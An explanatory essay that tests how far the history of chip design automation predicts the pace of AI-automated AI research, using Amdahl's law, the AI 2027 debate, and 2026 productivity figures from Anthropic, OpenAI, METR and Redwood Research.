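# Where the comparison with chip design automation fails for AI that automates AI research

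## How chips are designed, and how AI research compares

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the use of software to design computer chips and to check the designs before a factory makes them. Chip companies have relied on these tools since the 1980s. The tools run on chips, so computers have been helping to design better computers for about forty years. But people still decided what each chip should do, how to organise it and when it was ready to manufacture. The factory then took months to make it, however good the software was.

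AI research, the work of making better AI systems, is now being automated too. AI companies give a growing part of the work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. According to *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by the research institute Epoch AI for tracking this change, full automation would massively speed up AI progress. Some people doubt that and point to chip design, where decades of automation left several slow steps as slow as before. Whether the comparison holds depends on the details of the two kinds of work.

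### From specification to silicon

In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers drew circuits on graph paper, and technicians cut the shapes out of red film with craft knives. One slip could ruin weeks of work, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). Software has since taken over much of that labour, but unevenly. To show where, this section follows a single digital chip, such as an AI processor, through the design stages as they stood before about 2020.

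The chip begins with a specification, which states what it is supposed to achieve. Planners consider the market, the previous generation of products and the circuit blocks that other teams will have ready, then set targets for performance, power, area, cost and delivery date. For example, our processor might have to do matrix arithmetic twice as fast as its predecessor on the same power. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) describes the specification as mostly ordinary prose in text documents, slides and design notes. People did this planning, and managers had to approve the budget before the project went further.

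Architects then use the specification to make the main structural choices: how many arithmetic units the processor has, how much memory sits beside them and how wide the connections between them are. Doubling the units that multiply matrices achieves little if the memory cannot supply them with numbers fast enough, so architects simulate rough models of the chip before committing to a design. They pass on block diagrams and an area budget for each block. Computers ran the simulations, while people chose what to simulate and which design to keep.

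Next, engineers write the design in RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle. Reddi and Tschand, in *From Code to Silicon*, a primer for students, give the example of a counter that, at each tick of the clock, stores zero if the reset signal is on and otherwise adds one to the stored number. RTL code resembles a computer program, but all the parts it describes work at the same time. People wrote RTL, with software to catch simple mistakes, and reused much of it. Wong and colleagues estimate that a company designs only 20 to 30% of a modern chip's RTL from scratch and takes the rest from older designs and licensed blocks.

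Before anyone turns the code into gates, verification engineers check that it does what the specification demands. Simulators apply millions of random but legal inputs and compare the outputs with those of a reference model. Formal tools prove that a particular property holds for every possible input, but only on parts of the chip small enough for the method. People write the tests, pick the properties to prove and decide when they have tested enough. Coverage figures help them decide by showing which lines of code and which planned scenarios, such as two writes reaching the same memory address at once, the tests have exercised. According to Wong and colleagues, the first nine tenths of the test cases go quickly, but the rest can take weeks of tests targeted by hand. The team then freezes the RTL.

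Verification is the largest job in most projects. *Design Conductor* (2026), an account of an AI agent that designs processors, gives a common estimate of over 50% of total spending. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of such agents, puts verification at over 60% of the design cycle, and Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of project effort. The figures measure money, time and effort respectively, so the differences between them mean little.

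After this point, engineers left most of the work to software. Logic synthesis takes the RTL and a library of ready-made gates from the foundry (the company that will manufacture the chip) and produces a netlist, a list of the gates and their connections. The software searches thousands of alternatives for a good trade-off among speed, area and power, within targets that engineers set. Synopsys introduced the first commercial synthesis tool in 1987. After synthesis, a separate program proves that the netlist and the RTL compute the same thing, in case the synthesis tool made an error.

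Layout turns the netlist into geometry, with a position for every gate and a path for every wire. Nobody can place a billion gates by hand, so placement and routing programs did most of this work. Engineers still drew the floorplan, which assigns regions of the chip to its main blocks, and fixed the errors the programs left. UC San Diego (2018) described large teams spending more than a year on layout with the tools of the day, and quoted Dennis Sylvester of the University of Michigan on the thousands of errors that someone then had to fix by hand. The American defence research agency DARPA considered full automation of this stage ambitious enough to fund a programme, *IDEA*, which aimed to produce a finished layout within 24 hours with no person involved.

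Sign-off is the final set of checks and the decision to approve the design for manufacture. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) lists the main checks: the layout obeys the foundry's geometric rules, it matches the netlist, signals arrive on time, and the circuit still does what the RTL describes. Tools ran all of these, but they use approximate models of silicon, so Reddi and Tschand call the last step a judgment call, which people make from experience and the safety margin in the design.

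That decision leads to tape-out, the release of the finished design file to the factory. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils that light shines through to print each layer of the chip. One set costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process. Fabrication then takes months.

When the first chips come back, engineers check power, clock and reset, then run software to test one block after another. Machines apply the test patterns, and people diagnose any failures. If there is a serious fault, the company revises the design, orders new masks and waits for new chips; otherwise it approves the chip for volume production. First attempts usually fail in some respect. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon and 75% ran late. The respondents reported their own outcomes and a tool vendor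 sponsored the survey, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

This division of labour has begun to shift. In *ChipOmni* (2026), an AI agent took a small processor system from a written specification to a complete layout that passed the physical sign-off checks, without human help after the start. The design had about 224,000 working cells (standard blocks of one or more gates that tools assemble into a chip). AMD's latest AI processor has 320 billion transistors, so the result is better evidence about which stages an agent can now attempt than about the chips that large companies sell.

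### The stages of an AI research project

AI research has no standard flow as settled as the one for chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. The eight researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) described much the same activities as a loop, in which each result suggests the next hypothesis. For a comparison with chips, it helps to treat coding as a separate stage and to add a stage for taking an idea from the laboratory to a large model.

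The first stage of AI research is choosing which question to pursue out of hundreds. A team draws on earlier results, hunches and the company's needs to form a hypothesis, for example that a different mixture of training data would make a language model better at mathematics. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the skill of picking problems and experiments that turn out to be worth the effort.

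The team then designs an experiment: which models to train, what to change between them, what to hold fixed, and which score would count as an improvement. A full study usually has several rounds. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) presents the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that divides the work into a quick test of whether the idea works at all, a search for good settings, the main study, and ablations, in which the system removes one component at a time to see what each contributed.

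The next stage is coding and data preparation. Owen's interviewees spent much more time on this than on planning, though they thought planning just as important. Even the senior ones spent many hours programming and debugging. The interviews took place in 2024, before agents could write most of the code.

Running an experiment may only require starting a program. A large experiment has to be spread over many machines, and someone has to monitor it and step in when a run goes wrong. All of this uses experiment compute, the computing power that goes into testing ideas.

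Someone then has to interpret the results. If the mathematics score rose with the new data mixture, the cause could be the mixture, chance, or a bug. Failure is just as ambiguous. One of Owen's interviewees wondered whether a failed test by an agent would show that the idea was bad or only that the agent had made a mistake.

An idea that works on small models still has to work on a large one, which is expensive to train, so developers try to predict the outcome. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), describes "wind tunnel" experiments, a standard series of smaller training runs. From these the developers could forecast the final training loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, to within 0.01. But Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews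 with AI researchers, notes that some algorithms fail at small scale and work at large scale. Developers who relied on a wind tunnel would wrongly reject those. Epoch AI counts the decision to scale up a training recipe among the tasks that need taste.

In the last stage, someone decides whether to approve the model for use, based on tests of what it can do and how safely it behaves. They either release it, sometimes with restrictions, or order more training.

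For most of AI's history, people did all of these steps. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes that its people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up an approach. These judgment stages resemble the parts of chip design that people kept. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model, includes a five-level scale of automation in experiments that divides the work between AI and people in a similar way. At the third level, AI designs and monitors routine experiments but refers major failures, budget changes and important interpretations to people. AI identifies the research questions only at the fifth level.

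### The two processes side by side

| Chip stage | Nearest counterpart in AI research | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Choosing a question | Loose. A specification fixes in advance what counts as success; researchers often change the question as results come in. |
| Architecture | Designing an experiment | Fair. Both settle the structure before the detailed work, but an architecture binds a large team for the whole project. |
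| RTL | Coding | Close. Both produce text in a formal language that a computer can test straight away. |
| Functional verification | Debugging and checking the code | Partial. Engineers can hold RTL against a specification; experiment code can run without an error and still give a wrong answer. |
| Synthesis and layout | Compiling the code and starting it on a cluster | Weak. Ordinary software does most of this, and nothing corresponds to months of physical design. |
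| Sign-off and tape-out | Deciding to scale up | Close in kind. Both commit large sums on the strength of models or small trials, but a team can correct a training run while it is under way. |
| Fabrication | Running experiments and training runs | Partial. Both impose a wait, but many experiments are short. |
| Testing first silicon | Interpreting results | Fair. Both compare a prediction with what happened; researchers are also looking for the next idea. |
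| Approval for volume production | Approving a model for use | Close in form. A company can withdraw or retrain a model more easily than it can recall chips. |

Chip design and AI research correspond least at synthesis and layout, the stages where design tools achieved most. Automation also started from a different end of the process in AI research, where agents made their first large gains by writing code. The corresponding stage in chip design is RTL, which the older tools left to people.

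A chip team goes through the whole sequence once, returning to the factory only to fix faults, while a research team may repeat its loop many times in one project. These repeats are mostly small experiments that the team can abandon with little loss.

### Chip design in debates about AI progress

Chip designers now use machine learning alongside older tools, including to design the chips that run AI. In Communications of the ACM's *AI Reinvents Chip Design*, Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, says that preparing a library of standard cells used to take eight to ten people weeks or months, and that a learning system now does it overnight on a single graphics processor. NVIDIA's Hopper processors contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits.

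In 2021 Google researchers published a machine-learning method for floorplanning, and Google used the resulting layouts in its next generation of AI processors. In *ML is now automating parts of chip R&D*, a user of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, asked how big a deal this was. The user guessed that the effect would be small. The method might make AI training about 10% cheaper in the first year, with smaller improvements each year after that, and manufacturing was probably the real bottleneck.

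An engineer with experience in layout and verification largely agreed. The engineer wrote that better placement would hardly make chips faster, but would shorten the wait for layout software, which often runs for a week. Verification would still delay projects, and the engineer did not expect anyone to automate it within ten years. Another participant was more optimistic, writing that if automated design could deliver a custom chip soon after someone invented a new kind of neural network, that network might run ten or even a thousand times faster. The forecast about verification already looks doubtful, because five years later ChipOmni's agent was revising its own tests as well as its design, though only for a small chip.

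Chips come up in this debate as an input to AI progress. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* also treats them this way, and separates three feedback loops by their delays: days to months for improving AI software, months for improving chip technology, and years for building more chip factories.

Using chip design as a precedent is a bolder step. It means arguing that because specification, approval and fabrication kept setting the pace after tools had taken over much of the labour, their counterparts will set the pace of AI research too. Amdahl's law supports this argument, since the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can become. But the limits on chip design had several causes. The older tools were too narrow to work from a specification in prose, physics limits how quickly a wafer can be made, and a mistake in silicon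 costs millions of dollars. These limits may not all carry over to AI research, where agents can read the prose and a team can stop a bad run halfway.

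## What the chip comparison predicts about automated AI research

People who treat chip design as a precedent for AI research rarely set out the whole argument. As numbered steps, it runs like this:

1. Software tools made some stages of chip design many times faster.
2. Other stages stayed with people or depended on physical processes.
3. Those slower stages then set the pace of the whole.
4. AI research has stages of the same kinds.
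5. Therefore automation can speed up AI research only to a limit, which the slower stages set.

The argument appeals most to people who see today's AI systems as tools. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a split among observers. Some see the start of the feedback loop that the computer scientist I. J. Good described in 1964, in which machines design better machines and far surpass human intelligence. Others see ordinary tools inside workflows that people still run. That is also a fair description of chip design before about 2020.

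### Who has argued for each part

Few people dispute the first step. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, the chip design researcher Igor Markov recalls that people once thought of routing wires as a distinctly human skill. Undergraduates now study the algorithms for it, and placement programs routinely outperform human designers. Markov also supports the second step. He warns that an AI model asked for the best possible AI chip may produce anything if "best" isn't formally defined, so a person still has to write the specification.

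An early version of the third step appears in *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a LessWrong post by rwallace from around 2010. In the comments, rwallace pointed out that each generation of computers does more of the work of designing the next, yet the result has been steady exponential growth rather than an explosion. rwallace attributed this partly to a general form of Amdahl's law, in which the slowest step sets the pace. A reader called saturn agreed about the slowest step but argued that it was still human thought, unless Intel's engineers did nothing except press a button that made a new processor design. On that view, forty years of chip design show how fast progress goes when people do part of the work, but not what would happen without them.

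Another reader, soreff, worked on chip design software and reported that its running time was a major bottleneck in designing the next computers. If so, the tools already carried out some of the slow stages, and faster computers shortened them. That weakens the third step a little, although one engineer's comment is thin evidence about a whole industry.

The best source for the fourth step is a paper that rejects the conclusion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI-driven research could compress years of progress into months or less. It lists four things that might prevent this: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time whoever runs them, such as training runs of three months or more. The last two resemble the slow stages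 of chip design. The paper also mentions chips as an earlier technology in which better products improved the tools for making them. But it suggests that AI may differ, because AI systems could take over a growing share of the research, so that each advance would speed up more of the process than the last. It finds an intelligence explosion consistent with the evidence so far, though it acknowledges that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

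An Anthropic essay comes closest to stating the conclusion. It applies Amdahl's law to whole organisations and gives the company's own code review as an example, since people there now struggle to review code as fast as AI writes it. However, this argument belongs to only one of the essay's three scenarios. In another, AI systems build their successors without people, at a pace set by the supply of computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model in which some research tasks are reserved for people, so automation is never complete. Because the model assumes this limit, it can show what would follow from the limit but is not evidence that the limit exists.

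Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, drew a different argument from the history of computing. In a 2018 blog post, it argued that Moore's law, the long exponential rise in computing power, was the best historical analogy for self-improving AI. In the post's example, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially over more than thirty years, while the playing strength of chess programs, measured by Elo rating, rose linearly. If designing better machines is like chess, each improvement in intelligence will lead to less further progress than the one before. These diminishing returns would occur even if AI systems did every stage of the research themselves, so this argument needs separate evidence from the one about slow stages.

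### Amdahl's law and a 100-week project

The conclusion depends on Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, was writing about computers with many processors. Extra processors do nothing for the part of a program that has to run one step at a time, so that part limits how fast the program can finish. The usual formula is:

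S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the work being sped up, N is how many times faster that work becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole becomes. As N grows, p / N shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1 / (1 − p). In a computer, N is the number of processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this formula to work with AI, with agents in place of processors. The part that is not sped up, 1 − p, is the share of a task that is new enough to need human thought.

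A hypothetical research project lasts 100 weeks. The team spends 20 weeks choosing questions and designing experiments, 40 implementing them, 20 checking the results and 20 waiting for experiments and training runs to finish. Then AI agents take over the implementation.

| Stage | Before (weeks) | Implementation ten times faster | Instant implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
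| Implementing | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Checking | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Waiting | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 60 |
| Overall speedup | 1 | 1.56 | 1.67 |

The formula gives the same answers with p = 0.4. Agents that work ten times faster save 36 weeks, and infinitely fast agents would save only four more. The team cannot finish ten times sooner, in 10 weeks, while even one of the other stages takes 20 weeks.

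If AI research is like this project, further improvements in coding agents should soon make little difference to the pace of research, and unfinished work should build up waiting for the people who choose what to do and check the results.

The size of the cap depends on what we count as the whole process. rwallace gave the example of a new algorithm that handles 5% of a problem, where even an infinite speedup improves the whole by only about 5%. Jordan, another LessWrong user and an applied mathematician, replied that breakthroughs in applied mathematics often dealt with the main part of a problem. rwallace answered that every such problem is a small part of some larger one, and Jordan objected that this just moves the goalposts. Jordan had a point. Our project has no cap if we count only the implementation, and the cap becomes much tighter if we include the years it takes to build a data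 centre. Anyone who claims that AI research has a cap needs to say which stages they are counting.

### What the cap assumes

The 60-week minimum holds only if the stages stay the same, run one after another, and cannot replace one another, and if those AI has not yet taken over never speed up. Real projects break all four assumptions.

When a stage becomes faster, people often do more of it. Our team could keep its 100-week schedule and use the faster agents to build more. In 40 weeks of implementing, it would do what used to take 400, so the whole project would contain work that used to take 460 weeks, or 4.6 times as much as before. This is Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* gives as the counterpoint to Amdahl's because faster workers can take on more routine problems in the same time. But the 4.6 measures work done, and ten times as many experiments will rarely teach the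 team ten times as much. The team would also have to check ten times the output in the same 20 weeks. Extra output can even reduce the gain. If the agents' code doubled the checking time, the 64-week project would take 84 weeks, only 1.19 times as fast as the original.

Stages can also overlap, since researchers often plan the next experiment while the last one is running. If all 20 weeks of waiting overlapped with choosing and checking, the 64-week project would take 44 weeks. A team without AI could overlap the same stages and finish in 80 weeks, so the speedup from the agents would be only 1.8. Comparing 44 weeks with the original 100 gives 2.3, but that also counts the time saved by overlapping.

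A company can run many projects side by side too, which produces more results per year but doesn't bring any single result sooner. Splitting one project among many workers is harder. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes methods for splitting up work as a technology in their own right, and gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents, as an example. It suggests that these methods have usually improved quickly enough that a shortage of research inputs was the bigger constraint. If automation suddenly supplied far more research labour, dividing up the work could become the bigger constraint.

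Better work at one stage can reduce the amount of work at another. Suppose an AI system chose experiments so well that the team needed only half as many. Implementing, checking and waiting would each take half as long, and the project would take 60 weeks without anyone working faster. Instant implementation would shorten the project by the same amount. If implementation were also ten times faster, the project would take 42 weeks, a speedup of 2.4. More or better labour may also make up for scarce computing power, though economists disagree about how much.

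The last assumption, that the remaining stages never speed up, has the largest effect in our example. If agents also did the choosing and checking ten times faster, all the work would take 8 weeks. Adding the 20 weeks of waiting gives a total of 28 weeks, or 3.6 times the original speed. Even if the work took no time, the waiting would limit the process to five times the original speed. saturn made a related point about chips, that once the human bottleneck is gone, there is no guarantee that another will appear in the right place to slow things down as much.

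### The dispute over AI 2027

In 2025 these questions came up in an argument about *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI systems might come to automate AI research within a few years. The first of its milestones that matter here are a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply, and a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do the same for the best human researcher's job. *AI 2027* estimated that people working without AI help or more computing power would need well over a century to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. It then estimated that AI would speed up this work 5 times at the superhuman coder milestone, 25 times at the superhuman researcher milestone, and eventually 2,000 times, so that it would take only a few years.

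Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), a LessWrong post, objected that such speedups require AI to accelerate almost every detail of the process. Besides running experiments, Newman argued, developers collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and more complex models will require expertise from many other fields. Some of this work is bound to be harder to automate than the rest. A 2,000-fold speedup would shrink a 100-week project to about eight hours, which would have to include all the work that AI had not sped up.

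In the comments, Newman gave a numerical example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI gives little help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. One commenter accepted the reasoning but pointed out that AI systems can do a task faster than people without doing it better. If they ran at 30 times human speed on those ten activities, the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. Newman answered that speed is little use where quality matters most. If AI systems are bad at choosing experiments, many very fast ones will still choose badly, and people will have to choose them instead.

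Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more damaging reply, saying that Newman had misread the milestones. An AI system counts as a superhuman researcher only if it outperforms human researchers at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work. By definition, then, the hard-to-automate tasks have already been automated by the time the forecast applies its 25-fold speedup. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted this and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone was reached.

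But a superhuman researcher that has to be good at nearly everything will probably take longer to build, and people will have to build it without its help, as Newman said in the follow-up. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, expected a smaller delay. Coding tasks that take people months are also vague and hard to check along the way, so an AI system that could do them would already have many of the skills needed for the rest of research. Whoever is right about timing, Greenblatt's point applies to the forecast only once a superhuman researcher exists. Until then, AI systems that are excellent at some research tasks and poor at others, as today's are, can still run into the bottlenecks that Newman described.

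The forecast had also answered the Amdahl objection in advance. It described a hypothetical AI system that was far better than people at choosing experiments but did nothing to speed up implementation, which took half of the researchers' time. On a simple reading of Amdahl's law, such a system could never more than double the pace of research. But better experiments would make each week of implementation produce more progress, so research could go more than twice as fast. Halving the number of experiments in our 100-week project has the same effect.

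Newman replied that good choices cannot make up for every slow activity, and that AI would probably learn to choose well long after it learned to implement. The first point still stands, since a well-chosen experiment does not fix, for example, a shortage of expert-written training data. The second looks weaker than it did in 2025, because Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems can already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work.

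By the end, the disagreement had narrowed. One commenter imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster. The commenter assumed that mathematics needs no computing power, expected it to advance more than a thousand times faster, and concluded that any lasting bottleneck in AI research would have to come from computing power. Newman still asked whether such large speedups were possible with a fairly fixed supply of computing power, data and human experts, and how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check.

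A commenter on the follow-up argued for the large speedups by imagining the reverse case, an AI company with the same computing power as OpenAI but with researchers who are fewer, less skilled and a hundred times slower. That company would surely make much slower progress, the commenter reasoned, so faster and better researchers should make much faster progress. The commenter allowed that the two cases might not be perfectly symmetrical, and under Amdahl's law they are far from it. If the people in our 100-week project worked a hundred times more slowly, their 80 weeks of work would become 8,000, and the project would take about 80 times as long. If they worked a hundred times faster, they would finish their part in less than a week, but the 20 weeks of waiting would remain, so the project would be only 4.8 times faster. To gain much more than that, they would have to use their extra speed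 to reduce the waiting, for example by finding shorter experiments that told them just as much.

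## Evidence that AI research already shows the same pattern

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI agents do. Coding has become several times faster, but research as a whole has sped up much less, a pattern similar to that of the 100-week project. These figures are the best empirical support for treating chip design as a precedent, although most of them come from data the companies collected on themselves.

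### Code and code review

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The 80% figure measures how much of the code AI wrote. It doesn't measure time saved, since engineers still direct and review the work. The eightfold rise is in lines of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

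Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would not have spent that much of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's work.

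The largest gains come where someone has set the goal in advance. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not carry over to real training runs.

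As the amount of code grew, human review became the bottleneck, which Anthropic links to Amdahl's law. Its staff also have more new ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. The company's essay gives no figures for how long code waits for review, so we cannot tell how much the bottleneck delays the work.

### Agents, tasks and experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures the labour of agents directly. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, summed across all agents running at once.

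The measure counts agents' time regardless of results, so an agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach adds as much as one that solves a problem in six hours. Spending doesn't measure results either, though it shows that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth a lot of money. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000, at the prices customers pay.

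OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. That fits the idea that people have kept the judgment stages. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, and a plan may take a page while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. Planning would therefore look small even if agents did a good deal of it.

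Success rates are a more relevant measure. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may include much of the exploratory work.

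A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). So agents are still unreliable at some kinds of coding, the stage of research they are supposed to have taken over. An average success rate doesn't show this, and a single hard task can hold up a whole project.

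Outside tests also give reason for caution. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 trial of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from the institute's work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Use of Codex, the company's coding agent, rose over the same period, but OpenAI's supply of computing power also grew a great deal, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. A count of experiments also doesn't show how large they were or how much anyone learned from them.

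Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September, tries to cover all of the company's model research and development. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. It at least collaborated on about 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large chunks under close direction.

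The share that Claude led rose quickly from below 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). To measure automation, the report says, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. This method covers far more of the job than counting code does, but it relies on Claude models to assess Claude's own role.

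A speedup is also hard to estimate from a share of the work. If the 26% took no time and nothing else had changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, but the time spent on supervision reduces it.

### How much faster research goes overall

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. But in its April report on the model, Anthropic said that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

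These statements can all be true, partly because people overestimate how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still overestimate how much they help. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey by Anthropic and concluded that it provided little evidence, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

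Another difficulty is that faster work may not be proportionally more valuable. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not matter much to the project. Few of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains in value.

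*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a stricter definition. It asks how much faster all of a company's employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to give up AI in exchange. Redwood Research guessed that the answer for Anthropic was about 1.55 times, and thought 4 times very unlikely.

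Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reached a higher figure by starting from Anthropic's code output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, research output is then the square root of code output times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

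Kwa's estimate stays close to 2.8 whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would respond to faster coding by moving their time to other tasks. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and they would gain a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speedup per hour would explain the same output.

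The quality of the code affects the estimate more. AI probably speeds up unimportant code most, and adjusting for that lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although that figure comes from only ten people. If Anthropic's code has become longer by the same factor, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because output per person went from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in two quarters, when AI was already writing most of the code. He settled on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

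However productive researchers become, they still need computing power for their experiments. Redwood Research estimates the combined effect like this:

research speed = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

The speed of research doubles if labour and computing power both double, but increases less if only labour speeds up. Redwood Research also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. The table applies these assumptions to each estimate, holding computing power constant.

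| Estimate | Labour speedup | Research speed | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Anthropic staff's median answer, taken literally | 4 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| Speedup needed to double progress | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

So even if Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive, progress would not have doubled. The exponents are guesses, though, and Redwood Research considers quite different ones plausible. With a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7, the 1.75 would become about 1.3 or 2.1.

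Anthropic seems to use a much more pessimistic conversion. It said that doubling its progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or around a 40-fold gain if it started from the fourfold gain in the survey. Redwood Research found this hard to believe and asked the company to publish its model. The disagreement matters because Anthropic treats a doubling as a threshold for risk. If Redwood Research is right, the company is much closer to that threshold than its own conversion suggests.

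The formula also differs from Amdahl's law in that it sets no cap on the overall speedup. Redwood Research trusts the formula up to about a thirtyfold speedup in labour, which would make research 6.5 times as fast. In the formula, limited computing power holds research back, whereas in the argument from chip design, much of the delay comes from stages that people still do. A gap between productivity and progress is therefore weak evidence that human judgment is the bottleneck.

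Kwa's model gives a more direct reason to doubt that human work strictly limits research as a whole. Suppose every research result needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding had taken half of researchers' time and then became instant, they could do twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code. Either the extra code replaces some of the other work, or much of it is barely useful. Kwa has seen plenty of barely useful code at METR, including a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's tasks, so line counts alone cannot rule out a strict limit.

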